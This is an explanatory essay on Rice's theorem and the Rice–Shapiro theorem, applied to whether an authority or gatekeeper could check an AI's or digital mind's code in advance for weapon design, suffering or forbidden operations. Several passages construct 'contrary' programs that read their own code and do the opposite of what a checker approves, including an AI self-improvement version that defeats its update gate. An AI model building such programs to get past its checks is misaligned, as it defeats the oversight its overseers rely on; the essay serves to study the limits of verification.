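# Rice's theorem and the limits of checking programs for weapon design or suffering

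## Programs, what they do, and what a check is asked to decide

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation and published it in 1953. According to the theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Programmers mostly know the theorem as the reason no tool can find every bug. It also bears on how a society might regulate digital minds, meaning minds that run as computer programs, whether AI systems or emulations of a human brain.

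Suppose an authority receives the code of a digital mind and must decide, before anyone runs it, whether it will break either of two hypothetical rules. The weapon rule forbids designing a weapon of mass destruction inside a mind, even if the design never leaves it. The suffering rule forbids running any computation that suffers. A digital mind could break either rule without anything unusual happening outside the computer.

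The worry behind the suffering rule comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes "mind crime", which is harm that a computation does to morally significant beings inside itself, whatever its outward behaviour. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, a page in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes several ways this could happen. An AI that has to predict people may build models of them so detailed that the models are people too. Even mundane tasks can benefit from modelling people, since an AI would understand the directions on a toaster oven better with some model of whoever wrote them. A subsystem with a routine job, such as allocating memory, might work best as a self-aware agent. An AI considering changes to its own design might run and then delete very large numbers of conscious models of what it could become. Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime*,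 which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* discusses, uses the term more loosely for any abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds. The suffering rule applies whether a mind itself suffers or contains another that does.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that protective rules may need to cover harms that occur entirely within an AI's private thought, and that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run such minds, including privately owned computers. They imagine a digital inspector that has full access to a machine, reports whether a crime is under way, and then discards its memories of the visit. They also expect advanced AI to speed up inventions that make means of global destruction widely accessible. The weapon rule addresses this last concern at an earlier stage, when the weapon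 is still only a thought.

Inspecting a mind while it is running may be too late, at least for the suffering rule, because the harm has happened by the time anyone finds it. This makes it appealing to check the code before it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies this arrangement for ordinary AI assistants: the assistant writes a program, and a gatekeeper must decide from the code alone whether it may run. The gatekeeper knows exactly what the rule forbids, can read all of the code and has unlimited time, so any remaining obstacle is computational and not due to missing information. Assuming that the gatekeeper knows what is forbidden is generous for the suffering rule, since nobody can yet say which computations suffer. The assumption is still useful because it separates the problem of knowing what to look for from the problem of finding it.

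### Programs as texts

A program is a finite text, and another program can take that text as its input. Alan Turing made this precise in 1936. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, he wrote the rules of each of his abstract computing machines as a string of capital letters, then replaced every letter with a digit, which gave each machine its own number. He then constructed a single universal machine that reads the description of any other machine from its tape and carries out that machine's steps.

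A universal (or "Turing-complete") language is a programming language that can express every possible computation. "Possible" here relies on a thesis, accepted by most computer scientists, that Turing machines can compute anything a mechanical procedure can. Turing's definition sets no limit on time or memory, so a problem doesn't count as uncomputable just because solving it takes too much of either. If the authority's checker works mechanically, it is also a program in such a language, and its input is the text of the digital mind.

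Some programs in a universal language run forever on some inputs. For example, a program might read a whole number n, try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is n, and output that number. It outputs 3 when given 9, but searches forever when given 10. Such a program computes a *partial function*, which is a function that may have no value for some inputs. Functions with a value for every input also count as partial functions. Two programs compute the same partial function if, for every input, either both stop with the same output or neither stops.

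A language that rules out every endless program also rules out some computations that would have stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes a classic case, the primitive recursive functions. Programs for these always stop, but no primitive recursive program can run all the others.

### Three kinds of property

Here are three very small programs. Each takes a whole number, 0 or greater.

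- **Zero:** read n; output 0.
- **Countdown:** read n; while n is greater than 0, subtract 1 from it; output n.
- **One:** read n; output 1.

A *syntactic property* is a property of the program's text, such as its length or whether the word "subtract" occurs in it. A *semantic property* is a property of what the program does when it runs, and it can be extensional or internal. An *extensional property* depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, where failing to stop counts as giving no output. If one program has it, so does every other program that computes the same partial function. An *internal property* depends on how the program computes, so two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs can differ in it. The literature calls internal properties "intensional", a term unrelated to intentions.

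Zero and Countdown both output 0 for every input, so they share all their extensional properties. They differ internally, because given 1,000, Countdown performs a thousand subtractions and Zero performs none. Zero and One do the same amount of work in the same order but differ extensionally, because their outputs differ. Countdown and One differ in both ways. All three pairs also differ syntactically, but a syntactic difference need not affect how a program runs. For example, adding a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer skips, changes Zero's text but not its run.

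Countdown is one of infinitely many ways to write Zero. A programmer can always pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it, so every function that a program can compute has infinitely many programs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) describes these programs as different intensional descriptions of one extensional object, the function. A regulator therefore could not ban always outputting 0 by listing the forbidden program texts, because the list would have to be infinite.

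Whether a property is extensional or internal also depends on what counts as output. *Extensional collapse situations I* (2011) gives a standard pair of examples. Whether a program takes more or less than 100 steps on input 0 is intensional, while whether it gives any result on input 0 is extensional. But the same paper calls the distinction relative to what one takes a program's meaning to be. If running time counted as part of the output, Zero and Countdown would no longer have the same outputs.

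A digital mind that converses for years does not take in one number and return another, so somebody has to choose what counts as its input and output. The natural choice is to count everything it receives as input and everything it sends out as output. Pérez-Acle does roughly this. His observer sees the sequence of visible operations that a program performs, but not its internal steps or timing. On that reading, whether a program emails someone a weapon design is an extensional matter. Thinking up a design without sending it out seems internal, at least at first sight. Where suffering belongs is a separate dispute. Hertel (2025) argues in *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* that Rice's theorem does not settle whether a machine could detect consciousness in other machines.

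### Deciding, confirming and clearing

A property of programs is *decidable* if some procedure stops with the right yes-or-no answer for every program. For example, "contains the word 'subtract'" is decidable because a procedure can read the program's whole text and check for the word.

We can also decide whether a program halts, or stops, within five steps on input 10. To do this, we run it for five steps and see whether it has stopped. Zero has stopped by then, but Countdown, which has ten subtractions to do, has not. The same method works with a limit of five trillion steps. It takes longer, but the limit guarantees that the check will finish.

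Without the limit, the question becomes whether a program *ever* halts on input 10. We can still run it and watch. If it halts, the answer is yes. If it hasn't halted after five trillion steps, we still don't know the answer, because it might halt on the next one. Watching eventually gives a yes for every program that halts, but never gives an answer for one that runs forever. A property that some procedure can settle in this one-sided way is *confirmable* (or "semi-decidable"). Pérez-Acle compares this to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it rings.

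Reading the code is enough to tell whether many programs halt. Countdown's code, for example, shows that it always reaches 0. But Turing proved that no procedure can tell this for every program, so halting can be confirmed by running the program but is not decidable.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples illustrates why. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and checks whether each is the sum of two primes. If it finds one that is not, it performs a forbidden operation. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still open in November 2026, is that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is therefore safe if and only if the conjecture is true. It is a few lines long and has nothing hidden in it, but a gatekeeper who could certify it would have settled the conjecture. If the program instead stopped when it found such a number, the question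 would be whether it ever halts.

A question about programs is undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. The term doesn't apply to a single program, such as this one, because a correct procedure always exists for it: either the procedure that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is right, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability therefore leaves open that people or machines might work out the answer for each program they care about.

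Some internal properties are easy to decide and others are not. "Halts within five steps" is internal, since Zero and Countdown differ in it on input 10, and it is easy to decide, while "ever halts" is extensional and undecidable. Whether a program will ever carry out a particular instruction is also an internal property, and Turing showed that no procedure decides a close relative of it, whether a machine will ever print a given symbol.

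The authority may not need a perfect decision procedure, but it does need to know which mistakes its check can make. A check can clear a program that breaks the rule, or fail to clear one that follows it. A *sound* check never makes the first mistake, and a *complete* check never makes the second.

| | The check clears the program | The check does not clear it |
|---|---|---|
| **The program keeps the rule** | Correct clearance | False alarm (a complete check never makes this mistake) |
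| **The program breaks the rule** | Missed violation (a sound check never makes this mistake) | Correct refusal |

The terms "sound" and "complete" come from static analysis, which means inspecting code without running it. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) defines them in the same way, and *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) describes a sound analysis as one that does not claim to establish properties that do not hold. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that refuses every program is sound and one that clears every program is complete. Practical tools fall between these extremes, and according to *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024), their makers can usually reduce missed errors by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse.

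Most people would want soundness first for the weapon rule, because of the harm a single missed violation could do. The same is true of the suffering rule, but there, unlike in ordinary bug checking, a false alarm may prevent a mind that would have lived well from ever running. To avoid both mistakes and answer in finite time for every program, an authority would need a check that is sound, complete and certain to stop. Such a check exists exactly when compliance with the rule is a decidable property.

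## Rice's theorem and its proof

Rice's dissertation, which he wrote at Syracuse University under Paul Rosenbloom, already contained most of the results in his 1953 paper *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. The paper deals with sets of whole numbers. A program "enumerates" a set if its outputs, over all possible inputs, are exactly the members of that set. Rice proved that no procedure can always work out from a program whether the set it enumerates has a given property, unless the property is trivial. Textbooks now usually state the result for the partial function that a program computes.

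In words, the theorem is that no procedure decides a property of programs that is both extensional and non-trivial.

Mathematicians often write this with index sets. Every program has a number, so we can list all programs as 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φₑ for the partial function that program number e computes. Let C be any collection of partial functions that programs can compute. The index set of C is the set of numbers of all the programs that compute a function in C:

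I(C) = { e : φₑ is in C }

By Rice's theorem, I(C) is decidable only if C is empty or contains every computable partial function. This version of the theorem needs no separate condition that the property be extensional, because whether e is in I(C) depends only on φₑ.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates Rice's theorem with the function that adds 1 to a number. No procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program computes this function.

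### Why no program can decide halting

The usual proof of Rice's theorem starts from the halting problem, so we need to prove first that halting is undecidable. Suppose that it is decidable. Then there is a procedure, Halts, that takes any program text p and any input x, always stops, and answers correctly whether p halts on x. We could use Halts to write another program:

- **Q:** read a program text p; use Halts to find out whether p halts when its input is p; if yes, loop forever; if no, stop.

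A program can take its own text as input. For example, a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

Now suppose Q runs on its own text. If Halts outputs "halts", Q loops forever. If Halts outputs "does not halt", Q stops immediately. Halts is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure exists.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that the argument above does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, and neither does the word "halt", although most people credit the result to him. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He did prove that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, and this problem is equivalent to the halting problem. For example, we can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops, and then ask whether it ever prints that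 symbol. Lucas (2021), in *The origins of the halting problem*, traces the first statement of the halting problem to a 1952 textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene, and its name to a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing did give the computer scientist Christopher Strachey a proof in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey forgot the details. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

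The hard cases are programs that run forever without repeating themselves, such as one that searches through larger and larger numbers for something that does not exist. A program that returns to exactly the same state as before is easier to judge, because it will repeat itself forever and anyone watching can recognise this.

### From halting to every extensional property

Let P be any extensional and non-trivial property, and suppose that some procedure D decides it. Let Never be a program that loops forever on every input, and assume for now that Never lacks P. Since P is non-trivial, some program A has P.

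We could then use D to find out whether any program M halts on any input w:

1. Write a new program, called the wrapper. It reads an input x and runs M on w, ignoring anything that M outputs. If M halts, the wrapper then runs A on x and outputs the result.
2. Give the text of the wrapper to D.
3. If D answers that the wrapper has P, conclude that M halts on w. If D answers that it lacks P, conclude that M does not halt on w.

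If M halts on w, the wrapper gives the same result as A for every x, so the two compute the same partial function. Since P is extensional, the wrapper has P. If M does not halt on w, the wrapper never gets past M for any x, so it computes the same partial function as Never and lacks P. The conclusion in step 3 is therefore correct in both cases.

The three steps also always finish, because writing the wrapper only requires copying M, w and A into a template, D always stops, and we never run the wrapper itself. The steps would therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so D does not exist.

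If Never does have P, we apply the same argument to the opposite property, "lacks P". This property is also extensional and non-trivial, and Never does not have it, so no procedure decides it. If D decided P, we could decide "lacks P" by swapping D's answers, so D does not exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) instead keeps P and changes the wrapper to run M and then a program that lacks P. The wrapper then has P exactly when M does *not* halt.

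The proof infers that the wrapper has P because it computes the same function as A. This inference relies on P being extensional. The wrapper runs all of M before it starts on A, so the two programs differ internally, and if P were an internal property, the inference might fail.

The proof requires a language in which programs can run other programs, and a mechanical way of copying texts into a template. It does not depend on the details of Turing machines. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves the theorem for machines built from recurrent neural networks, which feed their earlier states back into themselves.

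### Example: a forbidden string

Suppose an authority gives up on policing thoughts and bans only a certain output. No program may output one particular string of characters, such as the blueprint of a weapon, on any input. Let P be the property of outputting the forbidden string on at least one input. P is extensional and non-trivial, and Never lacks it because Never outputs nothing. For A, we can use a program that outputs the forbidden string on every input. The wrapper is then:

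```
wrapper(x):
    M = "the text of some program"
    w = "some input for that program"
    run M on w, hiding anything that M outputs
    output FORBIDDEN
```

The wrapper has to hide M's output because M might itself output the forbidden string before halting, or without ever halting.

The wrapper outputs the forbidden string on every input if M halts on w, and never outputs anything if M does not. A checker that was right about every wrapper would therefore decide the halting problem. For instance, if M searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the wrapper outputs the forbidden string exactly when the conjecture is false.

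If the authority instead searched each program's text for the forbidden string, it would miss programs that store the string in encoded form and decode it just before output. The search would also raise false alarms, because a wrapper can contain the string and never output it.

It might seem that programs that run forever cause all the trouble, and that the authority could solve the problem by accepting only programs that are certain to halt on every input. That is not enough for this rule. Consider a program that runs M for a limited time:

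```
gradual(n):
    run M on w for n steps, hiding anything that M outputs
    if M has halted, output FORBIDDEN
    otherwise, output "nothing to report"
```

This program halts on every input. If M halts on w after 1,000 steps, the program outputs the forbidden string when n is 1,000 or more. If M never halts on w, the program never outputs that string. So to know whether the program *ever* outputs it, we still need to know whether M halts on w. Rice proved more generally that, even among programs that halt on every input, no procedure decides a non-trivial property of the set of all outputs a program can give. The same is true if we allow only primitive recursive programs.

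### The contrary program

Another proof of Rice's theorem does without the halting problem. Suppose again that D decides P. Let A be a program that has P and B a program that lacks it. Now consider a program that uses D to get a verdict on itself and then does the opposite:

```
contrary(x):
    me = the text of this program
    if D answers that me has P, run B on x and output the result
    otherwise, run A on x and output the result
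```

D is wrong about the contrary program however it classifies it. If D classifies the program as having P, the program computes the same partial function as B, so it lacks P. If D classifies the program as lacking P, the program computes the same partial function as A, so it has P.

For the ban on the forbidden string, the contrary program outputs the string if the checker approves the program and outputs something harmless if the checker rejects it, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

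The line in which the program obtains its own text looks suspicious. Many real programs can open the file that contains them, but the proof doesn't need this, because a program can always reconstruct its own text as follows.

Take a program text t with a gap in it. Let Fill(t) be the text we get by copying t, in quotation marks, into t's own gap. This is a simple mechanical operation. Now let t be the following text, where ▢ marks the gap:

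```
me = Fill(▢)
do something with me
```

Let c be Fill(t), the text above with a quoted copy of t in place of the gap. When we run c, its first line computes Fill(t), which is c itself. The program then has its own complete text and can do anything with it, including giving it to a checker.

This works in any universal language. Pérez-Acle lists the properties a language needs for it, and any universal language with an interpreter (a program that runs other programs from their texts) has them. So the authority couldn't get rid of contrary programs by forbidding programs to open their own files.

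The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem, which he published in 1938. Let f be any procedure that takes a program text, always finishes, and returns a program text. By the theorem, there is a program e such that e and f(e) compute the same partial function. To build e, we write a program that takes an input, reconstructs its own text, applies f to that text, and runs the resulting program on the input.

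Rice's theorem follows from the recursion theorem. Suppose D decides P. Then we can compute a function f that returns B for every program that has P and A for every program that lacks it, so for every program e, exactly one of e and f(e) has P. But by the recursion theorem, some e computes the same partial function as f(e), and since P is extensional, either both have P or neither does, which is a contradiction. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) identifies three things the proof needs: a way to run either of two given programs, a way to choose between them, and a program's access to its own text.

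In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) use the same construction to study AI systems that propose changes to themselves. An automatic gate must accept new versions that are improvements and reject all others. In their simplest case, the current version outputs 0 on input 0, and an improvement is any version that outputs 1 there. They construct a new version that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either accepts a version that is no better or rejects an improvement. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The construction adds a specific program on which a given gate fails.

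Such a program need not be much longer than the checker it defeats. It contains a copy of the checker, and Pérez-Acle shows that for a closely related program, the text added to the copy has a fixed length, however long the checker is. Keeping the checker secret would make a contrary program harder to write, but one would still exist, so the checker would still be wrong about some program.

Rice's own proof was different. He showed that if a procedure can confirm some property of the sets that programs enumerate, and at least one such set has the property, then the set of all whole numbers has it too. A procedure that decides a property can confirm both the property and its opposite. If a non-trivial property could be decided, the set of all whole numbers would both have it and lack it, which is impossible. The Rice–Shapiro theorem later described exactly which properties a procedure can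 confirm.

### What the theorem does not say

We can learn interesting things about what particular programs do, although people sometimes take Rice's theorem to mean that we never can. Rice may have encouraged this reading when he wrote that there is no effective general method for obtaining "any information" about a set from a program that enumerates it. But his next sentence is "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

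Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proofs about single programs, such as the proof that Countdown always outputs 0, because they need no general method. It also doesn't rule out a correct check for any given finite collection of programs. For example, some finite table contains the right answer for every program shorter than a million characters, although nobody may know how to fill it in.

Rice's theorem does not cover syntactic or internal properties, but some internal properties are still undecidable. *CSC 341*, a set of course notes by Peter-Michael Osera, gives the example of whether a Turing machine ever writes a 0 on its tape, which is undecidable even though the theorem does not apply to it. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a trait of an arbitrary machine, such as being moral or contained,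 is decidable. He concludes that deciding such traits is not necessarily impossible.

The theorem also does not determine how often a checker will be wrong. A checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because we could correct a finite number of mistakes with a list of exceptions. But infinitely many programs can be a tiny fraction of all programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proves that for one common type of Turing machine, a fast procedure decides halting for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger.

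This result is less useful than it sounds, because it relies on machines whose tape has a left end. A typical random program soon runs off that end and stops working. The proof fails for machines whose tape is infinite in both directions. For these, Hamkins and Miasnikov show only that a procedure can handle some fixed share of programs, such as the roughly 13.5% that contain no instruction to halt. The programs people submit for approval are also not random. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs as well as programs designed to defeat their checkers, and described the obstacle as "adversarial rather than typical". A low error rate on random programs would do little to reassure an authority if someone who wanted to build a weapon could write a program that defeats the checker.

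A checker might also flip coins and have at least a two-thirds chance of being right about each program. Moser and colleagues prove that their gate can't be built this way either. If it could, an ordinary program could always be right by working through every possible sequence of coin flips and choosing the more likely answer, but no ordinary program can always be right.

The theorem rules out only checkers that always answer and are never wrong. A checker that may answer "don't know", or that makes only one kind of mistake, can still be useful. For instance, the Java compiler refuses any program that might use a variable before giving it a value. No procedure can decide exactly which programs would do this, so the compiler also refuses some programs that would have run correctly. In one of Osera's examples, a program sets the variable only if a certain condition holds. The condition always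 holds, but the compiler refuses the program anyway, and the programmer has to rewrite it.

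## What can be confirmed when it cannot be decided

Rice's theorem is about procedures that must get both the yes answers and the no answers right. Often one of the two is much easier to get. Under the ban on outputting the forbidden string on any input, for example, an authority can confirm a violation by running the program until the string appears. It cannot confirm compliance this way, because however long it watches, it cannot rule out that the string will appear on the next step.

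The authority doesn't know which input might trigger a violation, and a run on the wrong input might never end. It can solve this by working in rounds, a method called dovetailing. In round k, it runs the program for k steps on each of the inputs from 0 to k − 1. If the program outputs the string on input 7 after 1,000 steps, the string appears in round 1,000. Every violation turns up in some round, so violations of this ban are confirmable.

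No procedure can confirm every case of compliance with the ban. Suppose one procedure confirmed every violation and another confirmed every case of compliance. We could run the two in alternate steps until one returned yes, which would always happen because every program either breaks the ban or complies with it. We could then decide whether any given program complies, which Rice's theorem rules out.

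The same reasoning applies to halting, which is confirmable but undecidable, so no procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. Most proofs that a property is not confirmable rely on this fact.

Running a program can confirm that it violates the suffering rule, but a test run of a mind that suffers would itself break the rule.

### The Rice–Shapiro theorem

A procedure that confirms something about a program must do so in a finite time, so it can check only a finite part of what the program does. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and the mathematician Norman Shapiro, shows that reading the program's code does not get round this limit.

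A function g *extends* a function f if g gives the same output as f wherever f gives one. It may also give outputs for inputs where f has none. A function is *finite* if it has outputs for only finitely many inputs. Suppose some procedure can confirm an extensional property P. By the theorem, a computable function has P exactly when it extends some finite function that has P.

Here is how this works for three properties:

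- "Outputs the forbidden string on at least one input" passes the test, because a single input and its output are enough to settle it.
- "Halts on every input" fails, because no finite function has this property.
- "Never outputs the forbidden string" also fails. The function with no outputs at all has this property, and every function extends that one. If the property were confirmable, every function would have it.

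The proof has two halves. The first shows that giving more outputs can never cost a function a confirmable property. Suppose that f has P and that g extends f but lacks P. For any program M and input w, we can write:

```
more(x):
    in alternate steps, run M on w and compute f(x)
    if f(x) arrives first, output it
    if M halts first, compute g(x) and output the result
```

If M never halts on w, this program computes f, so it has P. If M halts, any output the program took from f is also g's output, so the program computes g and lacks P. A procedure that confirmed P would therefore confirm that M never halts on w, which no procedure can do for every M and w.

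The second half shows that some finite part of the function must already have P. Suppose that f has P but extends no finite function that has it. We can write:

```
fewer(n):
    run M on w for n steps
    if M has halted, loop forever
    otherwise, compute f(n) and output the result
```

If M never halts, this program computes f and has P. If M halts after 1,000 steps, the program can give outputs only for inputs below 1,000, so it computes only a finite part of f and lacks P. Again, confirming P would confirm that M never halts.

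Rice's theorem follows much as in Rice's own proof, except that the function with no outputs replaces the set of all whole numbers.

To confirm a property, we also need a procedure that lists the finite functions that have it. We can then check the entries in parallel, running the program on each entry's inputs until its outputs match an entry. The theorem depends on allowing programs that run forever. For programs that always halt, Richard Friedberg found a property in 1958 that can be confirmed even though, for some functions that have it, no finite part of their behaviour shows that they do.

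### Certificates and three rules

Pérez-Acle applies these ideas to his gatekeeper, who must judge an AI assistant's programs before they run. The programs can do three things the gatekeeper could see: perform a forbidden operation, publish a value, or return an answer and stop. They can also run other programs internally without any of those programs' operations reaching the outside.

The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each may cover infinitely many programs, but every program it covers needs a certificate, which is finite evidence that a procedure can check in finite time. For example, a certificate that a program performs the forbidden operation could be the number of steps the program takes to reach that operation. The gatekeeper checks it by running the program for that many steps.

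The gatekeeper can try every possible certificate in turn. Each check ends, and the search will find a valid certificate if one exists, but it may never end if none does. A rulebook can therefore cover exactly the programs of a certain kind if and only if it is possible to confirm that a program is of that kind. If both rulebooks were exact, the gatekeeper could search for both sorts of certificate at once and would always reach a verdict.

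Pérez-Acle considers three rules, or "norms", separately. A program keeps the safety rule if it never performs the forbidden operation. It keeps the confidentiality rule if it publishes the same values in the same order whichever of two values a secret has. It keeps the response rule if it eventually answers every input. His first theorem gives the following results:

| Rule | Can violations be confirmed? | Can compliance be confirmed? |
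|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: never let what is published depend on the secret | No | No |
| Response: always eventually answer | No | No |

The argument for safety is the same as the one for the forbidden string. A program that runs M on w and then performs the forbidden operation is safe exactly when M never halts on w.

Confidentiality needs two programs, one for each "no" in the table. The secret is either 0 or 1.

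```
first(secret):
    run M on w
    publish secret

second(secret):
    if secret is 1, run M on w
    publish 0
```

If M never halts, the first program publishes nothing, whatever the secret is, so it keeps the rule. If M halts, the program publishes the secret and breaks the rule. Confirming that the program keeps the rule would therefore confirm that M never halts. The second program keeps the rule if M halts, because it then publishes 0 whether the secret is 0 or 1. If M never halts, the second program publishes 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1, so it breaks the rule. Someone comparing those two runs would see a 0 in one and nothing in the other, but could not tell whether the run with no output was stuck or just slow.

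This result depends on what counts as a leak. Pérez-Acle's observer cannot see how long anything takes. If a difference in timing also counted as a leak, the gatekeeper could confirm every leak by running the program with both secrets and comparing the runs step by step.

Response also needs two programs:

```
third(n):
    run M on w for n steps
    if M has halted, loop forever
    otherwise, answer 0

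fourth(n):
    run M on w
    answer 0
```

The third program answers every input if M never halts. If M halts after 1,000 steps, the program answers no input from 1,000 upwards. Confirming compliance would therefore confirm that M never halts. The fourth program answers every input if M halts and none if it doesn't, so confirming a violation would also confirm that M never halts. A gatekeeper who has seen the third program give a thousand answers still doesn't know whether it will give the next. Waiting for the fourth program to answer doesn't confirm a violation either, because the gatekeeper can't rule out that an answer will still come.

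The weapon rule and the suffering rule both say "never", so they most resemble the safety rule. But violations of the safety rule can be confirmed only because the gatekeeper can recognise the forbidden operation when it happens. Pérez-Acle describes this operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm". The event can be internal. If a program carries out a subtraction, for example, we can confirm it by running the program and looking at each step. An inspector who could see every step of a mind's computation, and who had a reliable test for when a weapon design was complete, could confirm violations of the weapon rule in the same way.

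### The Goldbach program

The program that tests Goldbach's conjecture performs the forbidden operation if it finds an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Such a number would be a certificate that the program violates the safety rule, and anyone could check it in finite time because there are only finitely many pairs of primes to try. To certify that the program is safe, the gatekeeper would need a proof of the conjecture.

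Nobody had published a proof of Goldbach's conjecture by early December 2026. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) still treated it as unproved on 4 December. But other famous problems about primes are being solved with AI. In November, Levent Alpöge used an AI model to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood had shown in 1924 that, if this hypothesis is true, exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture are rare (the number of them below X grows at most slightly faster than the square root of X), but the gatekeeper needs to know that there are none.

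GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, has also proved a weaker version of the conjecture, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*. The two numbers need not be prime in this version, but each must have an odd number of prime factors. The number 8 qualifies because it is 2 × 2 × 2. A prime has one prime factor, so Goldbach's conjecture implies this result, but the result does not imply the conjecture.

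A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would let the gatekeeper clear this program, but there would still be other safe programs it could not clear. Machine-checkable proofs are a kind of certificate. Since compliance with the safety rule is not confirmable, any system of such proofs that never certifies an unsafe program must leave some safe programs without a proof. This is closely related to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent system of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

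### Which rules about visible behaviour are confirmable

The Rice–Shapiro theorem concerns only the outputs a program gives when it stops, so a program that sends ten emails and then runs forever counts as the same as one that runs forever in silence. This makes the theorem a poor fit for a digital mind that converses for years. Pérez-Acle's second theorem instead covers everything a program visibly does while it runs.

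The theorem uses finite records. A finite record lists some visible events, in order, for each of finitely many inputs. A program matches the record if, on each of those inputs, its first visible events are the ones listed, in that order. What it does afterwards, or on other inputs, does not affect whether it matches.

The theorem applies to any class of programs defined only by visible behaviour, such as the programs that keep a certain rule. Membership of the class can be confirmed exactly when some procedure can list a set of finite records such that a program belongs to the class if and only if it matches at least one of them. We can therefore confirm that a program breaks the safety rule, because a procedure can list all the finite records that contain the forbidden operation.

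If a safe program runs forever, no finite record of its behaviour can confirm that it is safe. Another program could do everything in that record and then perform the forbidden operation, so any record that was enough to confirm the first program as safe would also wrongly confirm the second.

No general method can confirm every leak, for a similar reason. A program that publishes 1 when the secret is 0, and nothing when the secret is 1, breaks the confidentiality rule. A program that publishes 1 in both cases does everything the first one does and more, yet it keeps the rule. Nor can a general method confirm every program that answers all inputs, because a finite record covers only finitely many inputs and can't guarantee that the program answers the rest.

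The proof adapts the two halves of the Rice–Shapiro proof, but the program we build may already have done something visible by the time M halts, and that can't be undone. Suppose that program p is in the class, and that q visibly does everything p does and more but is outside the class. Pérez-Acle's program runs p visibly while running M invisibly. If M halts after p has produced n visible events, the program switches to q and hides q's first n events. Those match the events p already produced, so an observer sees exactly what q would have done from the start. If M never halts, the observer sees only p. Confirming that the program belongs to the class would again confirm that M never halts.

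Some programs run forever on every input and never do anything visible. Since such a silent program does nothing visible, every other program does everything it does, and possibly more. Any rule about visible behaviour must count the silent program as either keeping or breaking it. It follows that if the silent program's side of the rule were confirmable, every program would have to be on that side, and the rule would be trivial.

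So every non-trivial rule about visible behaviour has a side, either compliance or violation, that no procedure can confirm, and it is the side the silent program falls on. A program that does nothing complies with a ban on visible acts, so compliance with such a ban can't be confirmed, however carefully the banned act is specified. The same program violates a duty to respond, so violations of that duty can't be confirmed. The silent program alone doesn't show whether the other side can be confirmed. Violations of safety rules can be, but violations of confidentiality rules and compliance with a duty to respond can't.

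### Why "always eventually" is harder than "never"

Safety is also easier than the other two rules in a more exact sense. Logicians rank questions like these in the *arithmetical hierarchy*. They write each question as a condition that a procedure can check in a finite time, preceded by a series of "for every" and "there is" phrases. The question's level depends on how many times they have to switch between the two phrases.

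A program keeps the safety rule if:

> for every number t, the program has not performed the forbidden operation within t steps.

This has one "for every" and no switches, so it is on the first level. A program breaks the rule if there is a t for which it *has* performed the operation, which is also on the first level. A program keeps the response rule if:

> for every input n, there is a number t such that the program has answered n within t steps.

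The response rule requires that for every input there is some number of steps after which the program responds. It switches once, from "for every" to "there is", so it is on the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Two phrases of the same kind in a row count as one, so a ban on outputting the forbidden string, which covers every input and every number of steps, is on the first level. Dovetailing can put all the combinations of inputs and steps in a single list, so checking the ban takes one endless search. Checking the response rule takes a separate search for every input, and each search may be endless.

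Logicians compare problems using imaginary devices called oracles, and one of them shows that this difference is real. This oracle correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts, which no program can do. A gatekeeper with this oracle could decide safety with a single question. It would write a program that runs the assistant's program and stops only when the forbidden operation occurs, then ask the oracle whether the new program halts.

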